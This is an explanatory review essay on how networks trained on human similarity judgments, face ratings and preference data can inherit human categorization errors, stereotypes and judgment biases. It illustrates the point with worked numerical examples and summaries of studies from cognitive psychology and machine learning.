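In *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013), Gary Lupyan reports that educated adults often did not count scalene triangles, whose sides all have different lengths, as triangles. Some also classed 798 as odd. They made these errors with and without time pressure, even when they could state the rule in full. A sizeable minority believed that 400 is more even than 798, and this belief predicted how they handled other categories with strict rules, such as grandmothers. In *Even or odd*, Barncard (2013) describes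 asking people about a contest that was open to all grandmothers and gave each the same chance of winning. People tended to think that a 68-year-old with six grandchildren was more likely to win than a 39-year-old with one newborn grandchild.

The research consisted of 13 experiments with 1,117 adults in the United States and India, according to Pacific Standard's *Artificial Intelligence Will Have to Figure Out Which Triangles Are the ‘Trianglest’*. Most answers were correct, and Lupyan used several controls, such as spelling out the numbers, to rule out inattention and misreading. He thinks people mistake 798 for an odd number because, in their mental representations, it is closer to odd numbers than 400 is. He also thinks the same sensitivity to detail makes human thinking flexible.

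### Categories as regions around a center

An aligned network could acquire a similar weakness. Typical members of a category resemble many other members, so people often pair them with those members in triplets. Training then moves the paired members' vectors closer together, so typical members end up near the category's center, the average of all its vectors, while atypical members end up farther out.

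This matters for a classifier that assigns each new item to the category with the nearest center. Suppose the average bird lies at 0 on a line, the average seal at 5, and a penguin at 2. The classifier correctly labels the penguin a bird. If people find penguins rather seal-like and alignment moves the penguin to 3, the classifier will label it a seal.

Categories with strict rules can fare worse. Suppose a network places three-digit numbers on a line according to the share of their digits that are odd. Even numbers then average 0.35 and odd numbers 0.69. The number 798 has two odd digits, which puts it at 0.67, close to the odd average, so the classifier calls it odd. The classifier gets three quarters of all three-digit numbers right, and fails when the first two digits both differ in parity from the last. Checking only the last digit would always give the right answer, but no classifier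 can do that once the network has reduced each number to a single share. If the representation keeps the last digit as a separate entry, a classifier trained on enough labeled numbers can still learn the rule.

These examples are possibilities that researchers have not measured in an aligned network. AligNet's gains on the BREEDS benchmarks count somewhat against the prediction about penguins. But the scores are averages, so atypical kinds could have become harder to recognize while typical ones became easier. Splitting the scores by typicality would show whether this happened.

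Researchers have measured a related effect in networks that learned from images and text without this kind of alignment. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) asked vision-language models to rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs from 1 to 9. The rocks came from 30 categories defined by geologists, which provide a standard independent of what people find similar. The researchers turned each model's ratings into an eight-dimensional space, then used these spaces to predict how people in an earlier experiment had sorted 120 rocks into ten categories.

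The predictions came from a standard theory of categorization, the Generalized Context Model, which compares a new item with remembered examples instead of a center. Leaving out a term for random guesses, the probability that a person puts item *i* into category *J* is

$$P(J \mid i) = \frac{\left(\sum_{j \in J} e^{-c\,d_{ij}}\right)^{\gamma}}{\sum_{K} \left(\sum_{k \in K} e^{-c\,d_{ik}}\right)^{\gamma}}$$

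Here *d* is the distance between two items, *c* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and γ sets how strongly people favor the best match. People will probably assign an unusual rock to another category if it lies among that category's examples.

Spaces built from the ratings of GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout predicted people's answers, including their mistakes, better than a space built from people's own similarity ratings. This is partly because the human ratings were noisy, with only one or two for most pairs. Sanders and colleagues also fitted *c*, γ and the rate of guessing to the answers they were predicting, though these were only three parameters for 1,200 data points. The models had not trained on these human ratings, so they did not copy the confusions from them. The result suggests that a distance-based classifier can make human mistakes because its space has a human-like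 layout.

### Dogs, wolves and bones

A dog and a wolf are the same kind of thing, which psychologists call a taxonomic relation. A dog and a bone have a thematic relation, meaning that they play different parts in the same situation. Lawson, Chang and Wills (2017) give the example of mail, a thematic category that might include an envelope, a stamp and a postman.

Adults group things by theme when the thematic relations are meaningful and easy to notice, according to ten experiments in *Thematic relations in adults' concepts* (Lin and Murphy, 2001). Psychologists once thought that mainly children did this. Thematic relations influenced how adults sorted things into groups, what they inferred about them, and how they judged category membership. *Similarity is as similarity does* reports that people also tend to choose associated pairs over pairs of the same kind when explicitly asked about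 similarity, although leading theories of similarity do not count association.

People can pick the odd one out by similarity or by association. Landrigan and Mirman found that people answered such questions faster when consecutive trials relied on the same kind of relation. Whether pairing a dog with a bone is an error depends on the purpose. The pairing is sensible for arranging a pet shop but poor for training a network to recognize animals.

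The triplet loss treats both choices alike. Suppose a network sees a dog, a wolf and a bone, and gives the pair dog–wolf a probability of 0.63, dog–bone 0.23 and wolf–bone 0.14. Suppose that the human probabilities are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. With a temperature of 1, the loss changes with each similarity at a rate equal to the network's probability minus the human one. If training could adjust the dog's vector directly, a small step would change it in proportion to

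$$(0.50 - 0.23)\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{bone}} + (0.45 - 0.63)\,\mathbf{x}_{\text{wolf}}$$

Learning to pair dogs with bones moves the dog's vector toward the bone's and away from the wolf's. AligNet's teacher applies the same map to every image, so it cannot move one vector by itself. Learning this pairing therefore also changes the similarities of other pairs, including pairs that no participant judged.

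Few of the THINGS answers can have involved this choice. Its 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets. If the 4.7 million answers were an even sample of them, each pair would appear about eight times, and most triplets would not appear at all. A dog and a bone would usually appear with something unrelated, such as a lamp. Most people would probably pick the lamp as the odd one out, and training would then move the dog and the bone closer together even though no one had preferred association to kind. So a network could learn many associations from data containing few thematic choices that a zoologist would call wrong.

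This could confuse a classifier. Suppose the first number in each vector represents being an animal and the second represents having to do with pets, so the dog is (1, 1), the wolf (1, 0) and the bone (0, 1). A classifier given only one labeled animal, the dog, scores new items by their dot product with it. The wolf and the bone both score 1, so the classifier cannot distinguish the animal from the object. If the wolf is also labeled as an animal, the average of the two examples is (1, 0.5), and the wolf scores 1 while the bone scores 0.5. More labeled examples can therefore correct the confusion, as long as the space still represents the two relations along different directions.

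When AligNet regrouped lizards with other animals, it corrected a confusion based on appearance, so the result is weak evidence about associations like the one between a dog and a bone. A direct test would compare similarities for many pairs like dog–wolf and dog–bone, before and after alignment and in the control trained without human answers.

### What a dot product can and cannot express

Such a space cannot represent some features of human similarity judgments. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, questioned whether distances could represent these judgments. Distances obey three rules: minimality (the distance from a thing to itself is zero and never more than its distance to anything else), symmetry (the distance from *a* to *b* equals the distance from *b* to *a*) and the triangle inequality (the direct distance from *a* to *c* is never greater than the distance by way of *b*).

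Tversky's experiments on symmetry used 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent than the other. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two other groups of 77 students rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the order of the two countries reversed between groups. On average, students gave higher ratings when asked how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one.

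The asymmetry also appeared in an experiment where 32 people saw two letters flash up on a noisy background and said whether they were the same. One letter, the standard, stayed fixed for a block of trials. People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained all the lines of the other letter, as E contains F, and 12.4% of the time when the other letter contained the standard.

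Tversky explained these results with the contrast model, in which people compare sets of features instead of points in a space:

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A - B) - \beta f(B - A)$$

The function *f* measures how much a set of features stands out. The first set contains the features that *a* and *b* share, the second those that only *a* has, and the third those that only *b* has. People focus on the thing they are asked about, so the features only it has count for more, and α is larger than β.

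Suppose the shared features of North Korea and China have a weight of 5, North Korea's own features 2 and China's own features 6. With θ = 1, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the similarity of North Korea to China is 5 − 1.6 − 1.2 = 2.2. The similarity of China to North Korea is 5 − 4.8 − 0.4 = −0.2. If people are asked how similar the two countries are to each other, neither comes first, so α equals β and the difference disappears.

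A dot product is the same in either order, so a network that measures similarity this way cannot reproduce the asymmetry in human similarity ratings, whether or not that asymmetry is a flaw. The odd-one-out task also does not specify which item is compared to which, so training on its answers would not produce the asymmetry even in a network that could represent it.

The triangle inequality is different. Tversky gave an example in which Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbors, Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, and Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He offered this as an illustration and collected no ratings for it. Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, did. They assumed that similarity falls exponentially with distance, as in the model for the rocks, so that similarity is e^−*d*.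 Adding distances then corresponds to multiplying similarities, and the triangle inequality becomes

$$\text{Sim}(a,c) \ge \text{Sim}(a,b) \times \text{Sim}(b,c)$$

Yearsley and colleagues recruited 431 people online to rate the similarity of pairs of countries or other things from 1 to 9, then rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. If someone rates Jamaica–Cuba and Cuba–Russia at 7, both similarities are 0.75 and their product is 0.56. The inequality requires the Jamaica–Russia similarity to be at least this product, so a rating of 5, which rescales to 0.5, violates it. A quarter of all possible combinations of three ratings violate the inequality, and the researchers took this as the chance rate.

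For Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, 41.4% of people violated the inequality. The rate was significantly above 25% for 4 of the 19 sets of countries and 10 of the 21 other sets, and was highest for razor, knife and fork, at 59.4%. The researchers chose the sets to make violations likely, so the results show that violations occur but not how common they are. Some of the violations would disappear if the assumed curve were bell-shaped instead of exponential, because the inequality would be weaker.

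Dot products can express Tversky's example. Let the first number in each vector stand for being in the Caribbean and the second for communism, so that Cuba is (1, 1), Jamaica (1, 0) and Russia (0, 1). The dot products are

$$\text{Cuba}\cdot\text{Jamaica} = 1, \qquad \text{Cuba}\cdot\text{Russia} = 1, \qquad \text{Jamaica}\cdot\text{Russia} = 0$$

The last similarity is less than the product of the other two, which violates the inequality. With a temperature of 1, the triplet formula gives Jamaica and Russia each a 42% chance of being the odd one out, and Cuba a 16% chance. The straight-line distances between the same three points are 1, 1 and 1.41, which obey the triangle inequality because 1.41 is less than 1 + 1. So a network can match people's violations when it compares dot products, while a classifier that measures distances in the same space still obeys the triangle inequality.

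Dot products can violate minimality too. The vector (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with itself but 2 with (2, 0), so by this measure it is more similar to (2, 0) than to itself. Tversky notes that people in recognition experiments sometimes identify one object as another more often than as itself.

A symmetric similarity measure rules out asymmetric ratings, but a network that uses one can still make asymmetric choices when it has to pick among several answers. With Cuba, Jamaica and Russia, a softmax over the dot products picks Cuba as the country more like Jamaica with a probability of 73%. It picks Jamaica as the country more like Cuba with a probability of only 50%, because Russia is just as similar to Cuba. People show a similar pattern when they name associates, since "leopard" brings "tiger" to mind more often than "tiger" brings "leopard" to mind.

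### Letting context change the similarities

The dog is similar to the wolf in one respect and to the bone in another, but a fixed vector gives each pair only one similarity. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, let the similarity of two images depend on a third image, the context. For images *i* and *j* in context *c*, it is

$$s_{ij \mid c} = \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_i^{\top} \mathbf{A}_c\, \tilde{\mathbf{x}}_j, \qquad \mathbf{A}_c = \mathbf{B}_c^{\top}\mathbf{B}_c$$

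The tildes mark vectors that have been transformed by an affine map, which is the same in every context, and then rescaled to length 1. A single-layer network computes **B***c* from the context image. This matrix reduces each vector from 768 numbers to 16 or 32, keeping the directions that matter in that context and discarding or shrinking the rest.

In the dog example, a context could keep only the first number of each vector. The dog then has a similarity of 1 to the wolf and 0 to the bone. Keeping only the second number reverses these values. In an actual trial, the images were a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. The version without context picked the dog, leaving two vehicles. With a picture of a deer as context, the person picked the canoe, leaving two images with animals, and the context-sensitive version did the same.

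The training data came from an earlier experiment in which people saw a central image surrounded by eight others and selected the two most similar to it. Born and colleagues turned each answer into six triplets by combining the two selected images with each of the other six, and used the central image as context. They applied the method to the original and AligNet versions of three networks. The table gives the accuracy of the AligNet versions on new trials.

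| Network | AligNet version unchanged | With a new map but no context | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (trained without labels) | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP (trained on captions) | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT (trained on category labels) | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

Context added about nine percentage points in each case. Yearsley and colleagues had objected that theories with adjustable attention can explain violations of the triangle inequality only after the fact, because nothing independent determines what people attend to. The context-sensitive model partly answers this objection because it derives the weights from an image and predicts held-out answers.

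How the triplets were built probably accounts for some of the gain. The correct odd one out is always the image that the participant did not select as similar to the context image. A model could therefore do well by picking whichever image is least like the context, without changing how it compares the other two. Born and colleagues acknowledge that their construction may introduce regularities, and that it assumes the two selected images are more similar to each other than to the third. They do not report a comparison with a model that uses this shortcut. Each trial also had only one participant, so the model learned from single choices rather than from how people's answers were divided.

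The matrix **A***c* is symmetric, so within any one context the similarity is still the same in both directions. An asymmetric matrix would allow the two directions to differ. With rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), for example, the similarity of (1, 0) to (0, 1) is 1, while that of (0, 1) to (1, 0) is 0. Training such a model to match Tversky's asymmetries would require a different kind of judgment, in which people compare one image to another in a stated direction.

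## Stereotypes learned from judgments of faces and people

People form impressions of strangers from a glance at their faces. *Deep models of superficial face judgments* (Peterson, Uddenberg and colleagues, 2022) describes some of the attributes they judge, such as age and weight, as largely objective. Judgments of more subjective attributes, such as trustworthiness, are generally inaccurate, but people tend to agree on them, and they influence elections and criminal sentences.

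Such an impression is a shared bias if the standard is a stranger's actual character, and asking more people will not remove it. Some impressions may be partly accurate. In *Men's Sexual Faithfulness Judgments May Contain a Kernel of Truth*, men saw photographs of two women, one of whom had reported being unfaithful, and picked the faithful one more often than chance. But the study used few pairs, and the men were not accurate when they rated women one at a time.

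### A model of first impressions

Peterson and colleagues wanted to predict the impression any face would make. They generated faces with StyleGAN2, a network that had learned from 70,000 photographs to turn a list of 512 numbers into a realistic picture of a face. They discarded pictures with visible flaws and kept about 1,000. At least 30 people rated each face on each of 34 attributes by moving a slider, for example between "not trustworthy" and "trustworthy". This produced 1,020,000 ratings. The 4,157 raters were mostly from the United States, and about 71% described themselves as White.

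The researchers then fitted a linear model for each attribute. If **z** is the list of numbers that represents a face, its predicted average rating is

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_{512}\, z_{512}$$

They tested the models on faces left out of the fitting. For most attributes, *R*², the share of the variation in average ratings that a model accounts for, was between 0.5 and 0.8. Only "typical", "familiar" and "gay" were much harder to predict. Disagreement among people limits how well any model can predict the ratings, and for "familiar" the model came close to that limit.

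The weights **w** also define a direction in the generator's space, so the same model can edit a face. Adding β**w** to **z** and generating a new picture makes the face look more trustworthy if β is positive and less trustworthy if it is negative. Suppose each face were described by only two numbers and its predicted rating were 50 + 6*z*₁ + 8*z*₂. A face at (1, 2) would have a predicted rating of 72. With β = 0.1, the edit would move it to (1.6, 2.8) and raise the predicted rating to 82.

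Editing one impression often changes others. Making a face look smarter sometimes adds glasses, and making it look more trustworthy changes its smile and makes it more feminine. To edit smartness while holding trustworthiness constant, the researchers take the smartness direction **s** and subtract the part that lies along the trustworthiness direction **t**:

$$\mathbf{s} - \frac{\mathbf{s}\cdot\mathbf{t}}{\lVert\mathbf{t}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{t}$$

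The result is at a right angle to **t**, so moving along it leaves the predicted trustworthiness unchanged.

The researchers tested the edits in 20 further experiments with about 1,000 new participants. Each experiment used 50 faces, either generated or from real photographs, and set one attribute to its average level or half a standard deviation above or below it. Participants' ratings of the attribute rose with its level in 19 of the 20 experiments. The exception was the familiarity of real faces, an attribute the researchers had included because its model performed poorly.

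The models therefore predict impressions fairly accurately, but this is not evidence about anyone's character. The faces used for fitting don't belong to real people, so they have no actual trustworthiness to predict. The researchers also changed how trustworthy a real person looked just by editing a photograph. Peterson and colleagues describe the ratings as measurements of biases and stereotypes that the raters share.

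This is direct copying, because the biased judgments were the training targets. A network may also have to learn very little to copy them. StyleGAN2 did not change, and each attribute needed only a weighted sum of numbers that the network already used to draw faces. Peterson and colleagues warn that their data and models could perpetuate the biases they measure. They also found that the generator produces too few Black faces, which may be one reason the model for how Black a face looks fell further short of its limit than most others.

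### One judgment stands in for another

A network trained on one social judgment may also learn others. *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces* (Keles, Lin and Adolphs, 2021) studied this by fitting linear models to people's ratings of 183 photographs of White faces on 14 attributes, using three sets of features. The first came from a network trained to recognize individual people, the second from a network trained to recognize objects, and the third consisted of 30 measurements such as nose width and skin brightness. The researchers then tested the models on five other collections of faces, rated by different people.

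The features from the person-recognition network predicted people's ratings best, with an average rank correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.43 for the object-recognition features and 0.38 for the measurements. When the researchers removed the color or hair from the pictures or evened out the brightness, the average correlation fell by 0.05 for the person-recognition features and by 0.28 for the object-recognition features. *Learning to see people like people* (Song, Atalla and colleagues, 2017) had earlier found the opposite ranking when predicting 40 social judgments of 2,222 faces, so the best kind of network may depend on the pictures. In both studies, a linear model could predict social judgments from the features of networks that had never been trained on such judgments.

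However, the models also predicted judgments other than the ones they had learned. The model for "feminine" also predicted how aggressive, competent and criminal people thought a face looked. The model for "trustworthy" predicted ratings of "feminine" and "criminal" better than ratings of "trustworthy". This happens because people's ratings of different traits are correlated. According to research that Keles and colleagues cite, two to four underlying dimensions typically account for more than 70% of the variance in ratings of faces. If the faces that people find trustworthy are mostly those they find feminine, then the directions for those two traits in the network's space are nearly the same.

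An employer who screened applicants with a model of "trustworthiness" might therefore be sorting them partly by how feminine they look. Peterson and colleagues' subtraction could remove this overlap, but only after someone had suspected gender and collected ratings of it. The attribute that explained most of the overlap also varied with the type of image. It was apparent gender for computer-generated faces, trustworthiness for research portraits with neutral expressions, and attractiveness for photographs from social media. Keles and colleagues left out other races, so their results do not show how far a model of one impression would also sort people by race.

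### Similarity judgments without labels

Researchers who ask people how trustworthy a face looks are asking for a stereotype. Odd-one-out triplets name no trait, so they might seem less likely to elicit stereotypes. For *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) collected 638,180 such judgments of 4,921 faces from 1,645 people. They told the annotators to ignore expression, pose, lighting and background. They then trained an entire network on the answers, partly because an existing network's features might add their own biases.

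A penalty during training pushed the network to use few dimensions, and 22 of its 128 remained. To interpret these, the researchers arranged faces in order along each one and asked people to describe the pattern. Some dimensions corresponded to "male", "female", "black", "white", "east asian", "south asian", "elderly" and "young". Others were for the shape of the face or the hair. Two corresponded to smiling and neutral expressions, which shows that the annotators did not always follow the instruction to ignore expressions.

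The network had therefore learned social categories without category labels. It had also learned how typical faces were of those categories, since faces that other people had rated as more typical of a gender or race tended to have higher values on the matching dimension. On several collections of labeled photographs, the dimensions identified such attributes about as well as networks trained on labels.

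The choice of faces probably contributed. The researchers had sorted a larger collection into 56 groups by estimated ethnicity, gender and age and sampled evenly from them, so the faces differed in these respects. A network could also learn to distinguish men from women without human judgments, since the person-recognition features that Keles and colleagues used contain information about gender too. A gender dimension is therefore weak evidence that a network copied the dimension from people. Human judgments may have more influence on how much weight the network gives this dimension when it compares two people.

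Andrews and colleagues measured this separately for each annotator. They gave annotator *a* a weight *m* between 0 and 1 for every dimension *d*, and defined the similarity of faces *i* and *j* for that annotator as

$$s_{ij \mid a} = \sum_d m_{ad}^2 \, x_{id}\, x_{jd}$$

where *x* is a face's value on the dimension. Suppose there are two dimensions, age and width, and three faces: an old wide one (1, 1), an old narrow one (1, 0) and a young wide one (0, 1). An annotator with weights of 1 for age and 0.5 for width gives the two old faces a similarity of 1, the two wide faces 0.25 and the remaining pair 0. The triplet formula then makes the young face the odd one out with a probability of 54%. For an annotator with the weights reversed, that probability falls to 26% and the old narrow face becomes the likeliest choice.

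The researchers tested whether the weights captured real differences between people by predicting 80,300 judgments of new faces. Accuracy was 61.7% with each annotator's own weights and 52.8% when the weights were randomly swapped among annotators. Another person's weights may predict worse than no personal weights at all, so the drop may somewhat overstate the benefit of knowing who is judging.

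The weights also reflected the annotators' backgrounds. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which of two national groups an annotator belonged to, based on the person's weights, and did the same for ancestry. Given one random member of each group, such classifiers correctly identified which was which 86 to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the groups' weights differ consistently, although the differences could be small. A network trained on pooled judgments therefore learns a compromise that depends on who took part. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators were demographically unbalanced.

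### From a category to a stereotype

A dimension for gender or ethnicity reflects that some faces look alike to people, and most of these resemblances are real. It becomes part of a stereotype only when something connects the category to a trait or role that the face gives no evidence for, such as honesty or a profession. In the models of Peterson and colleagues, this connection comes directly from the ratings. A similarity space contains no traits, so the connection has to come from how the space is later used.

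The weight of the dimension can make that connection more or less likely. Suppose a network represents photographs of people at work by two numbers, one for gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and one for wearing a hard hat (1 if they are, 0 if not). A classifier has one example of an engineer, a man in a hard hat at (1, 1), and scores new photographs by their dot product with this example. A man without a hard hat (1, 0) scores 1, while a woman in a hard hat (−1, 1) scores 0. If we halve the first number in every vector, the man scores 0.25 and the woman 0.75. The network represents gender in both cases, but the classifier treats being a man as better evidence of being an engineer than wearing a hard hat only in the first case.

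Alignment could therefore produce stereotyped behavior even if no participant expressed a stereotype. If people group photographs mostly by gender, training gives gender more weight, and rules based on gender become easier to learn from a few examples. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025), which aligns video networks with people's judgments of social similarity, warns of inherited human bias and calls for broader studies of it. This effect is plausible but has not yet been measured.

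The dimensions in *A View From Somewhere* reflect how people look to strangers, which may differ from how they identify themselves. Andrews and colleagues show that their network can classify people by race or gender, but they do not condone using it this way because of that possible mismatch.

A model might call men and women trustworthy equally often and still have no basis for judging anyone's trustworthiness from a photograph. *FairLens* (2026), a set of tests for vision-language models in hiring, legal and medical settings, checks separately whether a model's decisions differ between groups and whether the model makes judgments that a face cannot support.

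### Stereotypes absorbed from pictures and text

Networks can also acquire stereotypes about people without being trained on people's ratings of faces. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) examined CLIP, which represents pictures and text in the same space and so already connects faces with words for traits. The study compared CLIP's representations of faces with those of phrases taken from two psychological theories of social judgment. CLIP's associations resembled people's impressions, including some stereotypes, and a broader smile moved a face closer to positive descriptions.

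Networks can also learn social biases without text. *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (2022) cites evidence that two leading image models had learned biased associations that could not have come from category labels, because the models were trained without them. Steed and Caliskan state the same conclusion in the title of their 2021 paper, *Image representations learned with unsupervised pre-training contain human-like biases*. If most photographs of offices in a collection show men, a network that learns which things appear together can associate men with offices. This is absorption, because people took and shared the pictures for other purposes. *PASS* (2021) offers a drastic remedy, a replacement for ImageNet that contains only photographs without people.

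People associate women with nursing, much as they associate dogs with bones, because the two occur together. Neither association is part of what the words mean. In *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026) tested whether stereotypes are weaker in definitions than in associations. They built three networks of words. The first linked about 12,000 words to the responses that came to people's minds, the second linked each word to the words in its definition, and the third linked words by category, such as "doctor" to "neurologist". They built the same three networks from the answers of two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

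To measure a stereotype, the researchers activated a word such as "woman" and let the activation spread along the links. At each step, a word keeps half its activation and passes the rest to its neighbors. If "woman" starts with 100 units and has two equally strong links, to "nurse" and "mother", each receives 25 in the first step. After many steps, they compared how much activation had reached "nurse" from "woman" and from "man". They did this for five pairs of gender words and 172 stereotyped words about traits, professions, home and career, and art and science.

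For all four topics, stereotypes in the human data were strongest in the free associations and much weaker in the definitions and categories. The language models showed no consistent pattern. In Llama's definitions, for example, traits stereotyped as male were closer to the male words, but professions stereotyped as male were closer to the female words. The models also confused category with association. When asked for the opposite of "chair", which has none, they tended to give a word like "table".

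Abramski and colleagues suggest that definitional knowledge helps people control their stereotypes. The evidence is indirect, because the human definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database, while the associations came from thousands of ordinary participants. The difference between the two sources may be due as much to WordNet's careful editing as to how people's memories are organized. Under either explanation, training data collected by asking people what first comes to mind is likely to contain more stereotypes than data collected by asking what a word means.

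Larger language models still make such associations. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt fixed one attribute of the main character, such as religion or income, and the researchers recorded which other attributes the model added. They kept combinations that were at least twice as common as expected. For example, if 10% of all characters worked in finance but 25% of Jewish characters did, that combination would be 2.5 times as common as expected. A panel of 247 people in the United Kingdom then rated how harmful these associations were.

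Each model produced 20 to 45 associations that the panel considered harmful, and 12 of the 23 models linked Jewish characters to finance. More capable models did no better, even though some score almost perfectly on older tests that ask them to recognize a stereotype. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two of the ten languages, so a test in English alone would miss many of them. Le Jeune and colleagues, most of whom work for the company Giskard AI, think the models probably inherited the shared associations from similar training text and alignment methods. Inheriting them from training text would be absorption, and inheriting them from alignment could include copying, but stories from finished models are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

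## Judgment biases in language models

Language models can make errors of judgment as well as repeat stereotypes, and these errors could come from any of three stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, mostly written by people, and could absorb biases from that text. In instruction tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to questions and requests. In preference training, people rate or compare answers, and the model learns to write answers they would rate highly. In the last two stages, the model could copy biased judgments from the example answers or ratings.

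Such biases include anchoring, the framing effect and belief bias. In the framing effect, people prefer a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, whether or not it follows from the premises.

Researchers usually test for these biases by asking a question with and without a misleading element. In a benchmark by Malberg and others, a manager decides what share of some testing equipment to assign to a new protocol. A second version begins with the question of whether the manager intends to assign more than 74%. If the model's average answer rises from 50% to 70%, it has anchored on that number. The benchmark scores each bias from −1 to 1, where positive scores mean the answers shifted in the same direction as people's do and 0 means no shift.

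### Swapping the fine-tuning data

An earlier study by Itzhak and others found stronger biases in instruction-tuned models than in the pretrained models they came from. The instruction data may contain the biases, or instruction tuning may bring out biases the models already had. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested these possibilities by swapping the instruction data between two open models.

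OLMo-7B already had a version fine-tuned on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and T5-11B had one fine-tuned on Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each model on each collection three times, with different random seeds, and measured 32 biases in the 12 resulting models. If biases come from the instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same collection should have similar scores. If they come from pretraining, a model's scores should change little when the collection changes. The table shows the scores for four of the biases, averaged over the three runs.

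| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Framing, anchoring and belief bias varied with the pretrained model, while loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, varied with the instruction data.

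To compare all the biases at once, the researchers treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space. Models with the same pretraining were 1.18 apart on average, and models with different pretraining were 1.33 apart. For instruction data, the distances were 1.24 and 1.28. The researchers also used a standard measure of how well groups separate, which is 1 for perfectly distinct groups and near 0 for overlapping ones. It was 0.104 for pretraining and 0.028 for instruction data, and only the pretraining result was statistically significant. Six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other groups had fine-tuned showed the same pattern. Pretraining therefore mattered more, but the groups overlapped heavily. Single biases also varied a lot by chance. In the three runs of T5 with Flan, the scores for favoring one's own group were −0.04, −0.08 and 0.67.

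Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. This does not establish that the models absorbed them from human text, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture. Both models learned from human text, so a bias that both absorbed equally would not show up as a difference between them. Fine-tuning also has a larger role than "mainly" might suggest. On the belief-bias test in the table, the two models scored 0.04 and −0.03 before fine-tuning, while the original fine-tuned versions scored −0.32 and 0.50. The researchers suggest that pretraining creates a latent bias that fine-tuning brings out, but they did not measure the latent bias. The experiment also did not include preference ratings.

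### Ratings that favor familiar text

People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that this tendency, which they call typicality bias, affects preference ratings and makes models' answers less varied. They measure how typical a response is by the probability that a pretrained model gives it. For a given prompt, and leaving out a noise term, the reward *R* for a response *y* is

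$$R(y) = U(y) + \alpha \ln p(y)$$

where *U* is how useful the response actually is, *p* is the pretrained model's probability for it, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for the correctness and helpfulness of each response. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the more typical response got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Raising the difference in typicality by one standard deviation raised the odds that raters preferred the more typical response by 42 to 47%.

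Some of this preference may be sound, since familiar wording may make one of two equally correct responses clearer. Zhang and colleagues also examined four other datasets, where the preferred response was the more typical one about 54 to 62% of the time. But this comparison did not control for correctness, GPT-4 supplied the ratings in one of the datasets, and another mixed human and automatic ratings.

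Preference training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the pretrained model. The best solution multiplies the pretrained model's probability for each response by exp(*R*/β) and rescales the results. Substituting the reward above gives the trained model's probability *q*:

$$q(y) \propto p(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{U(y)/\beta}$$

If several responses are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises their original probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a pretrained model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20%. With α and β both at 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the probabilities become 65.8, 23.7 and 10.5%. With α at 0.4, the exponent is 5 and the model tells the first joke 92% of the time. A mild preference for familiar text can therefore make a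 model repeat itself far more than its raters would have wanted.

However, the estimate of 0.57 cannot be used directly in this formula, because the formula uses the log probability of the whole response, while the estimate is for the average log probability per token (a word or part of a word). For a response of 200 tokens, 0.57 corresponds to a weight of about 0.003 on the log probability of the whole response, so with β at 0.1 the exponent would be only 1.03. The ratings therefore support the direction of the effect but do not show how much of the narrowing it causes.

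Other evidence points to preference training. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that preference training reduced the variety of a model's answers, while instruction-style fine-tuning preserved it. But fine-tuning examples can also narrow a model's writing. The same paper says Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock story pattern, with a character named Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's fine-tuning data.

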